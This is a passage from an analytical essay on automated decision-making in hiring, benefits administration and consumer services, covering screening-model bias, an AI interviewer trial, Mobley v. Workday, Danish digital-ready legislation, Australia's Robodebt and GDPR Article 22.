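Much of the vote's effect may come from added noise, even though it looks like the better remedy. If the two small models had voted at random, the vote would still have halved GPT-4o's bias, from 82% to 41%, because two random votes overrule the large model a quarter of the time. An employer could reduce almost any bias by adding noise and end up with worse decisions. Before adopting the vote, an employer should check that the panel can still distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

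### More applications, more screening

If screening models favour machine-written résumés, applicants have a reason to write theirs with AI. AI also makes applications quicker to write, so people can send more. Employers who receive more applications have less time for each and a stronger reason to use software to read them.

Suppose 100 people are competing for 50 jobs and each sends ten applications. Of these 1,000 applications, 5% succeed. If AI lets everyone send 50, there are 5,000 applications for the same 50 jobs, and 1% succeed. People's chances of finding work don't change, but each employer has five times as much to read. Someone who still writes ten careful applications by hand can now expect 0.1 job offers instead of 0.5, unless employers notice the extra care. As in the race between trading firms, each applicant has a reason to send more, but applicants gain nothing when everyone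 does.

The incentives are clear, but the size of the effect isn't. "Hidden Workers" described growing numbers of applicants before AI writing tools were common, and Xu and colleagues tested how models judge summaries, not how many applications people send. Better writing may also help employers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that helped people write their résumés led to more hiring.

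Applicants can also get past some filters by adding detail, which takes almost no effort with AI. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm in the Philippines, gives online applicants an "engagement score" based on how much detail they provide and rejects those below a threshold. People who walk into one of the firm's offices skip the score, and all who are eligible get an interview. About a quarter of the firm's applications were made in person in spring 2025.

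### An AI interviewer that got more people hired

The best evidence that a machine in the hiring process can help applicants also comes from PSG. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied 70,884 applications for customer service jobs that the firm received between March and June 2025. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two.

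The voice agent, called Anna, told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Of the applicants assigned to Anna, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants assigned to Anna were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revision of *Voice AI in Firms* that the people hired from this group were no less productive.

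PSG's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse than it did. Before learning the results, 61% predicted lower-quality interviews from the AI, and only 15% predicted a higher rate of offers.

One explanation is that Anna interviewed more consistently, covering more topics on average and drawing out more of the information recruiters rely on. Recruiters also graded the people they had interviewed themselves, and may have judged those interviews more harshly than Anna's. But harsh grading alone wouldn't explain why people who accepted offers after an AI interview were 6% more likely to still be employed a month later.

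When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that applicants may have found the AI fairer, more standardized or more convenient, since it is always available. The 78% figure may slightly overstate their enthusiasm, because Anna phoned people who were slow to choose and asked them to decide during the call.

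In a survey, 3.3% of people interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only about one in seven of the people invited completed the survey, so this comparison is less reliable than the figures on job offers. In 5% of AI interviews, the applicant ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical problems.

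Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with PSG after the study, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the random assignment makes the main results hard to dismiss.

These findings are less certain to hold elsewhere. PSG hires continuously and makes an offer to anyone above a quality bar, so hiring one applicant needn't take a job from another. When an employer has a single vacancy, a better interview can change who is hired but not how many people are. The jobs also consisted largely of talking to people. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, warns that a conversation can reward a style of speaking unrelated to the job.

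The experiment's results don't justify the filters that rejected Dana, because Anna interviewed almost everyone and left the decision to a person, while a filter rejects applicants before anyone has interviewed them. An employer could even replace its filters with an AI interviewer, since interviewing another 300 people would no longer take up its recruiters' whole week.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

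Dana would find it hard to sue over her rejection, because she wouldn't know what had caused it. The plaintiffs face the same difficulty in *Mobley v. Workday*, a large American lawsuit over screening software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, according to the law firm Fennemore. He alleges that the company's AI recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs and almost never got an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

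Workday says it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", legally someone who acts on another's behalf (Proskauer, another law firm, describes the ruling). If that theory succeeds at trial, a supplier could no longer leave all the responsibility with its customers.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed people over 40 to join the age claim against Workday together. The main issue is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages older applicants even if nobody intended it to. Lin thought the court could examine this for everyone at once, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. A month earlier, President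 Trump had told federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of disparate impact, which makes private lawsuits like this one more important.

Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period. Workday's AI didn't necessarily reject them, because employers can use the platform without turning on the features at issue. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

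On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to reject the plaintiffs' request to bring wider class claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the arguments. Members of the group must show that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The company also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

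If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers were using the disputed AI features, and many applicants may be blaming them for ordinary rejections. But applicants could tell similar stories about employers with and without the features even if the rejection rates differed. If employers without them rejected 95% of older applicants and employers with them rejected 98%, almost all older applicants to either group would report a rejection, although the features would have cut their chances by more than half.

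Testing for that requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained. This leaves applicants unable to find out whether software read their career history, even though it can read all of it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Audits and deadlines

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to address bias in hiring software before anyone has to sue. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's.

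An audit like this doesn't cover age, so it wouldn't settle the claim against Workday. It also wouldn't test whether the software scores machine-written résumés higher. A filter for employment gaps that screened out carers would show up only if it rejected noticeably more women than men.

Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation, which could exceed half a million dollars over a year. But penalties deter only if someone looks for violations, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with enforcement. Connecticut has a simpler rule. Since 1 October 2026, employers there can't cite their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

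The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in June the EU agreed to delay them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date for hiring tools as 2 December 2027 and reports that the duties haven't changed.

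The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the wider package as a way to help companies comply with the law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gained time. Supporters of strict rules have a different reason to be disappointed, because applicants must wait another 16 months for the protection. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI did start on schedule in August 2026, though Anna already did this.

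There is little sign so far that any of these measures has changed how employers screen applicants. The EU's main duties don't apply yet, Connecticut's rule is two months old, and no court has decided whether Workday's features discriminate. Some employers may have switched features off to avoid being sued, but outsiders couldn't tell. Researchers could learn a lot by asking employers again whether they use the six-month gap filter, which about half of US companies used in 2021.

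## Laws and benefits offices redesigned for automatic decisions

Unlike a job applicant rejected by a filter, someone turned down by the benefits office cannot apply elsewhere. In both cases, the important decision may come long before anyone applies, when someone writes the rules the software will follow.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies came to automate their decisions. Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. But officials also phoned students to ask how they were getting on.

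The student grants department installed computers in the mid-1960s. Before a computer could print decisions, officials had to sort them into standard categories, which required standard information. Automating each step therefore forced them to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept whatever the computer proposed. A detailed new law in 1986 removed that task too. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

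Speeding fines also became automatic in 1990. Until then a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could consider why the driver had been speeding. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law didn't allow this. At first the collection agency didn't even print its phone number on the fines.

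Discretion moved from officials to the people who design the system, because they have to settle what a vague word in the law means before software can apply it. The designers of the Dutch grants system, for example, turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula that a court later rejected. A wrong formula harms everyone it covers, not just the people one biased official deals with, but correcting it also helps everyone at once.

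Bovens and Zouridis don't want the old officials back. Software can't judge applicants by whether they came by car, and they cite research in which legal decisions improved when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors in that research occurred when the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. This casts doubt on governments' hopes of making automation safe by having an official approve each result.

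They worry about rigidity, since a system may be unable to consider a fact that would change a fair person's mind. They propose hardship clauses, public access to the decision trees, and checks by parliament on how designers have translated its laws. They also note that Dutch politicians never explicitly debated whether the change was desirable.

### Denmark writes its laws for computers

Danish politicians made the choice openly. In January 2018 all the parties in parliament agreed that new laws should be ready for digital administration from 1 July. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018), the Danish digital agency's handbook for ministries, explains the seven principles:

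1. Write simple, clear rules.
2. Support digital communication.
3. Make automated processing possible.
4. Use the same concepts and data as other authorities.
5. Handle data securely.
6. Use existing public IT systems.
7. Prevent fraud and errors.

When a bill departs from a principle, the ministry has to explain why in the notes. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Enkle regler, mindre bureaukrati* sets a target of 1 billion kroner in administrative savings in 2020 and 3 billion in 2025.

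The third principle depends on objective criteria, meaning conditions that software can check against a record. The handbook contrasts "majority of the year", which an official may have to interpret, with "more than 250 calendar days per year", which a computer can count. A majority of the year is 183 days, so someone with 200 days would pass the first test and fail the second. A ministry that replaced the first test with the second would therefore change who qualifies. It could write 183 days instead, but it would still have to decide whether a day spent partly abroad counts, for example.

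The handbook suggests that a ministry study past decisions, turn the common patterns into fixed criteria and leave the remaining cases to officials' judgement. Suppose officials have nearly always granted a benefit to people who have been ill for more than six months, and have sometimes granted it to others. The law could pay the first group automatically and let an official consider everyone else. Most applicants would get an answer sooner and hardly anyone would lose. Automatically refusing everyone who had been ill for less than six months would be even cheaper, but people with a good case would lose out.

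Danish officials still decide matters such as how often a child should see a divorced parent. According to the handbook, automating simple cases gives them more time for hard ones. *From discretion to algorithms* describes a pressure to leave them fewer such decisions. Managers bring in software robots to save money on routine work, but the robots then need more of it, which lawmakers can create by removing discretion from the law. The Prussian foresters similarly planted forests to match their tables.

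Lawmakers have also changed who is responsible for an offence so that machines can enforce the rules. Danish cities restrict older diesel vans, lorries and buses, and cameras check number plates against the vehicle register. A plate identifies only the owner, so the owner is liable unless the driver accepts responsibility, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) explains. A haulage firm can look up who was driving, but someone who lent a van to a friend depends on the friend to accept responsibility.

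### What the Danish reviews found

In the first two parliamentary sessions, the secretariat that checks bills commented on 218 of 519. The 2021 evaluation also surveyed interest organisations and researchers. Half thought the programme had helped at least somewhat to make digitisation respect people's legal rights, while a third saw little or no such effect. Forty-seven percent thought it had made life at least somewhat easier for citizens and businesses. These are opinions about a programme that was less than three years old, and judging by the percentages, only about 30 respondents gave them.

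Ministries now adopt about 80% of the secretariat's recommendations in whole or in part, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025). This shows that ministries listen to the secretariat, but it doesn't tell us whether citizens are better off. The same review found that no ministry was systematically revising its older laws, many of which limit how simple an amendment can be. Other governments have borrowed the idea. Germany and Norway have similar schemes, and the European Commission decided to apply a digital check to all its new legislative proposals from 2025.

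The early pension was a hard test of the approach. Before the 2019 election, the Social Democrats promised that people with long working lives could retire up to three years before the state pension age. They wanted objective criteria, so that the pension would be a real entitlement. In *Digital-ready legislation in Denmark*, Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt (2025) studied how the promise became law. They conclude that simple, objective rules are hard to write because people's lives aren't simple. Any rule that counts years of work has to deal with parental leave, part-time jobs and missing employer records. They also conclude that politicians increasingly pass laws too fast for the detailed work on data that such rules require.

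The principles also have little legal force. A law that ignores them is still valid, and Røhl and colleagues know of no ministry that has faced a sanction for a poor assessment. The open agreement of 2018 did not lead to much openness about the details either. *The double darkness of digitalization* argues that the choices people make when drafting these laws are neither well described nor well debated. Bovens and Zouridis made a similar complaint about the Netherlands.

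### Compulsory digital post

Danish authorities send letters digitally, and the law requires people to use online self-service for many applications. According to the notes to a 2012 bill, if someone applies another way without good reason, the authority gives them guidance and then rejects the application.

People in Denmark can get an exemption from digital post. Authorities must also offer another way to apply to people they can't expect to use the website, for instance because of a disability, dementia, homelessness or poor language skills. But about one in five Danish adults has some difficulty dealing with the authorities online. Many of them can probably finish a form eventually, or with a relative's help, so they may not qualify for an exemption even though the service has become worse for them.

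A fixed criterion has helped some of these people. Each authority used to decide what evidence it needed before excusing someone from online self-service, so a person could qualify at one office and not at the next. Since 2023, an exemption from digital post has been enough evidence. People must still ask each authority separately, which seems unnecessary when the state already has the exemption on record.

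Denmark's human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, wants the law to require a published assessment of how each new digital service for citizens affects their rights. At present, ministries mostly decide for themselves how much to write about the effects on citizens.

### Benefits paid without a claim

Automatic administration works best when the state already knows who should get the money. In 2020 the Danish government gave a tax-free 1,000 kroner to people on public support, including pensioners and students, to encourage spending during the pandemic. Anyone who had received one of the listed benefits for April 2020 qualified, and the payments reached 2.2 million people in eight days. If each had applied and an official had spent ten minutes on every form, the work would have taken about 367,000 hours, or a year for more than 200 staff.

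Denmark used the same approach in 2023 to help vulnerable families with inflation. In most cases it paid them automatically, using existing records of the number of children at home and the benefits their parents received.

People often miss out on benefits because they don't know about them, can't manage the form or are ashamed to ask. An automatic payment can reach these people. It also treats two people with the same record alike, which the Dutch grants officials did not. Gøtze (2024) counts equal treatment and efficiency among the clear benefits of digital-ready law, but warns that such law needs a fair balance between fixed criteria and discretion.

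The 2.2 million figure counts the people who got the money but not those whom the records missed, so it doesn't measure take-up. Sensibly, anyone who thought the system had overlooked them could apply. But a payment that depends on another benefit, such as social assistance, will miss people who are entitled to that benefit and never claim it, and they may be the ones who need it most. Researchers could measure the gain from automatic payment by sampling eligible people and comparing how many receive an automatic payment with how many receive one they have to claim.

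### Robodebt

Government offices can automate demands for money as well as payments. Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. But the tax office had figures for the whole year. Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the system calculated a debt.

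In a simplified example, Mia earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, with no earnings. She can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. Her income for the year is A$13,000, so averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system calculates that her benefit should have been (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 lower each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$2,275, though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

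The table compares Mia with two other people who also earn A$13,000 in the year and spend 13 fortnights on benefits.

| Person | Earnings each fortnight while on benefits | Earnings reported | Real debt | Debt found by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 | A$2,275 |
| Ben, who has a steady part-time job | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Carl, who hides his earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,525 | A$2,275 |

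Averaging gives the right result for Ben because his income never changes. It can't distinguish Mia from Carl, and it would let Carl keep more than half of what he owes, so the method was poor even at catching people who cheated.

Many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. If a student works full-time after graduating, averaging can make it look as if they hid a salary while studying.

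A caseworker could have asked Mia's employer when she had worked there. Under Robodebt, she had to disprove the debt herself, which could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Someone who had lost the payslips or never opened the letter could end up with a debt that nobody had checked.

*Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission, reports that the Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, and recovered almost A$752 million from them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

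### What the royal commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

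Holmes called averaging used without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology", in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Goulburn Post reported that Holmes described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission rejected as untrue former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice. It made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

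Some people went without food, and some died by suicide, as a result of the Robodebt scheme, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). On 23 June 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in Australian history, in addition to an earlier settlement of A$112 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each.

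SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of this appears to be the A$1.73 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded, since that amount and the two settlements add up to about the total. In September parliament passed a law that makes the new payments tax-free and stops them from reducing people's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that claimants should receive the payments before the end of 2026, about 11 years after the scheme began.

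Robodebt applied a rule that the law didn't contain, whereas Bovens and Zouridis feared that software would apply the law too exactly. The law required fortnightly income figures, but the government used annual ones because those were what it had.

The Danish approach would be to make the law match the data. If Australia's parliament had based benefits on annual income, Mia's debt would have been legal. She would also have received A$175 less each fortnight while she had no wages. Changing the law in advance is much better than ignoring it, because people know the rules and politicians have to defend the choice, but the new rule can still be a bad one.

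Denmark's debt records cover millions of debts and vary in quality. A law allows the authorities to rely on standard assumptions when they have reasonable doubts about the data, and gives them longer to collect. According to the 2021 evaluation, the alternative was to write off a great deal of money or check millions of debts by hand. That is a serious argument for the law, but a debtor whose record is wrong could still pay too much.

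### When objections become cheap to write

In 2012 the Danish tax authority made almost 900,000 deductions from payments it owed people, to settle their debts to public bodies. The tax tribunal decided 132 complaints and upheld four, wholly or in part. A later bill used these figures to support making deductions without first hearing from debtors or checking their finances.

Few complaints may mean few mistakes, or they may mean that people don't understand the decision or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Australians repaid hundreds of millions of dollars that they didn't owe.

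AI tools make appealing much less trouble. A person can give one the letter from the benefits office and ask it to write an objection. If people appealed against just 1% of those Danish deductions, the tribunal would have 9,000 cases instead of 132. At five hours a case, the work would rise from less than half of one full-time job to about 27 full-time jobs. Some of the objections would be good ones that nobody would otherwise have made. Others would be hopeless but well written, and might take just as long to read.

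An office could charge a fee for objections, but this would deter people with little money whether or not they were right. It could also have software decide the objections, but in the Dutch grants system a person looked at a case only after someone objected. It would be better to use software to group objections by reason. If 3,000 people object because the system ignored their parental leave, an official can settle the question once and correct every affected record, including those of people who never complained.

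Language models could also reduce the need to remove discretion from the law, because they can read a letter about an unusual situation without needing the fixed criterion that older software did. Letting a model decide would be risky, though. In the hiring experiments, models tended to favor machine-written summaries, so someone who described their own hardship might do worse than someone who had an AI tool describe it. It would be safer to have the model send an official any letter that mentions something the rules don't cover.

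An AI agent could help some of the Danes who struggle with online forms, as it could help disabled people use other websites, if it acts with their permission and they can check what it sends. The office would still need to accept applications from people who don't want an agent or can't tell when it has made a mistake.

Ministries could also use AI agents in drafting. Before a ministry adopted a 250-day test, an agent could apply the old and new rules to last year's records and list who would lose out. That would be more useful than an agent that wrote bills faster, since Danish lawmakers already work too quickly to check the details. Parliament would still have to decide whether those people should lose out.

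The monitoring body that the royal commission recommended could use sorted objections. With Robodebt, it would have seen many people reporting the same error and could have investigated while the scheme was still new. It would also need the power to suspend a scheme, because public criticism alone took years to stop Robodebt.

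## Laws that guarantee a route for humans

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people in the EU a legal right to have a human involved in some automated decisions. It covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects on someone or affect them about as seriously. Refusing a loan would usually count, but choosing which advert to show usually wouldn't.

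Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with three exceptions. An organisation can still decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to step in.

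That guarantee doesn't cover decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must include suitable safeguards, but lawmakers choose what they are. So someone refused a benefit may have a weaker right to a human than someone refused a phone contract, who, unlike the benefit claimant, can go to another company.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The word "solely" seemed to make Article 22 easy to avoid. If software scores a loan applicant and a bank employee signs the refusal, a person has formally made the decision.

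The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in the case of a woman who had been scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and refused a loan by a bank. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. That view would have left her without a remedy, because the bank's decision involved a person and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the American lawsuit over its hiring software, Workday makes much the same argument as SCHUFA.

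The court didn't set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores surely meets the test, while one that refuses 60 after looking at their income and savings probably doesn't. Lenders and regulators could argue for years about the cases in between.

In February 2025 the court made these decisions easier to challenge. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation an ordinary person could follow, and that providing a formula was not enough. It suggested that a company could show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

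It is hard to tell how well these laws work in practice, because organisations don't have to publish how many people ask for a human or how often the human changes the result. Both figures would be easy to collect. If almost nobody asks, people may not know they have the right. Reviewers who almost never change a result may not really be reviewing the decisions.

### The proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data law. The new wording would let an organisation make decisions by software alone, but only in the same three situations. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

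The list of situations is the same either way, but the change could matter in borderline cases because EU courts tend to read exceptions narrowly. The bigger change was to the contract exception. The Commission wanted an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A person nearly always could, so the Commission's reading leaves companies much more room to automate than a strict reading of "necessary", which leaves them little.

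National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected much of this. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later Council draft, dated 21 May 2026, rewrites the article but keeps the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. It moves the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide a court but isn't binding in the way an article is. Under the recital, a company should also use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but the comparison doesn't include having a person decide.

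In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) thinks the contract clarification was the most useful part of the Commission's rewrite and regrets its move to a recital. Barczentewicz also complains that the draft leaves the criteria for decisions based on profiling to the European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators. But the Board already had that task under existing law.

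The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on a position for the whole package on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). That article and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* are mainly about cookies and AI training. Neither mentions Article 22, so it probably wasn't the main dispute by then.

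The old wording applies for now. The European Parliament still has to settle its position before the final negotiations can start. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that the responsible commissioner hopes this will happen in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to one member of parliament expects it to take until after February.

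### Whether a reviewer helps

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer simply approves whatever the software decided. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green looked at 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. They tend to accept the software's advice when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong themselves.

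Green thinks these policies can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off on each case, and can blame that official when something goes wrong, without ever having to explain why it uses the system.

Review can introduce more mistakes than it corrects. In a made-up example, software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each catches a fifth of the mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. That fixes 10 decisions and spoils 19, so after 50 hours of work, 59 are wrong. With half an hour for each case, the reviewer might catch four-fifths of the mistakes and still overturn 2% of the correct decisions. The table also shows what happens if the reviewer looks only at cases where someone objects, assuming that half the people with a wrong decision object,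 as do 4% of everyone else.

| Who gets a review | Time per case | Total hours | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 50 |
| Everyone | 3 minutes | 50 | 59 |
| Everyone | 30 minutes | 500 | 29 |
| People who object | 30 minutes | 32 | 31 |

Reviewing objections seems an efficient use of reviewers' time. It also partly answers Green, because people who object can provide evidence the software never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter, which gives the reviewer more than a hunch to go on. But 25 of the 31 remaining mistakes affect people who never objected, so an office should also check a random sample of uncontested cases.

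A reviewer needs the original records, because more time won't help someone who sees only a score. It is probably better to form a view from those records before looking at the software's answer.

Reviewers also have to be free to disagree. A loan officer who overrules a low score gets blamed if the borrower defaults, but if the officer follows the score and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. So the officer will follow the score, however much time the bank allows for review. To change that, the bank would have to stop penalising reasonable overrides that turn out badly.

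Even a good reviewer can't repair a bad rule one case at a time. Someone who checked Robodebt's arithmetic would have found it correct. Green would require an agency to justify a system before using it, show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and submit both the justification and the evidence for public approval. This is slower, but the evidence needn't be hard to get. The agency could mix old cases with known answers into its reviewers' work and count how many mistakes they find.

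### Getting past the chatbot

Most people who want a human have a more ordinary need, such as a refund. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a broad consumer law. According to Austria's Social Democratic party (SPÖ, 2026), it includes a right to a human contact. In the party's press release, Elisabeth Grossmann, a member of the European Parliament, describes passengers who try to claim compensation for a cancelled flight, get stuck in a loop with a chatbot and give up.

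When passengers abandon a valid claim because they can't reach a person, the airline keeps the money. Suppose an airline gets a million messages a year. A chatbot can answer most of them, but a fifth of the customers want a person, which costs the airline €4 each time, or €800,000 in total. If the airline stops offering a person and 20,000 people abandon valid claims of €250 each, it saves the €800,000 and another €5 million in compensation. The staff would have cost less than a sixth of what the passengers lost. Competition doesn't do much to stop this, since people choose a flight by price and timetable and learn about the complaints process later.

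EU consumers already have a narrower right of this kind. Under rules that took effect in June 2026, if a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to sell loans or insurance online, customers can ask to speak to a person before signing. Spain has also passed a customer-service law that gives people the right to reach a human.

A US Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them to a person in the United States. The location requirement is meant to protect American jobs, since a worker in Manila could also fix a customer's billing problem.

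A company can easily honour any of these rights without helping the customer much. It can hide the option to speak to a person behind ten questions, or leave the customer on hold for an hour, and then connect them to someone who can only read out the chatbot's answer. To be of much use, a law has to limit the wait and require that the person can fix the problem, for example by issuing a refund.

The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the national governments have not taken positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for large cross-border breaches.

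The benefit of the human contact alone is unclear, because the estimates of consumer harm cover everything from subscription traps to manipulative design. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, cites the Commission's estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. Grossmann says that unfair practices online cost consumers almost €8 billion a year. The Commission's figure includes the value of lost time, which may explain some of the gap.

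Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, thinks the proposal still leaves too much to users. They have to know they have a right to ask for a person and find the button, and those who struggle most with a chatbot may be the least likely to do either. A company could instead transfer anyone who has asked the same question twice to a person.

### Shops that must take cash

Since late 2020, New York City has barred most shops and restaurants from refusing cash or charging customers more for using it. This most helps people without a bank account. About 4% of American households had no account in 2023, according to a federal survey. Others like cash because it helps them stick to a budget or keeps a purchase private.

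A law requiring businesses to accept cash keeps a way of paying that doesn't need a bank's approval or leave a record with a card company. It doesn't guarantee a cashier, since a machine can take notes and give change.

Compliance is hard to measure from complaints, because someone whose cash is refused for a $4 coffee will usually go to another café instead of writing to the city. Inspectors could get a better figure by trying to pay with cash at different businesses.

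Shops pay to handle cash, and most of the cost stays the same however few customers use it. If a shop spends $200 a month storing cash and getting it to the bank, that is 20 cents a sale with 1,000 cash sales, and $2 a sale with 100. Shopkeepers therefore have more reason to object as customers switch to cards, even though many of those still using cash by then are people who can't switch.

The same thing can happen to a counter at a benefits office, because each application made there costs more as other applications move online. A legal duty to offer an alternative to the website, like Denmark's, stops an office from closing the counter for this reason. Paying for the counter out of the savings from automation would be fairer and would give managers less reason to make it unpleasant to use.

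### People who prefer the machine

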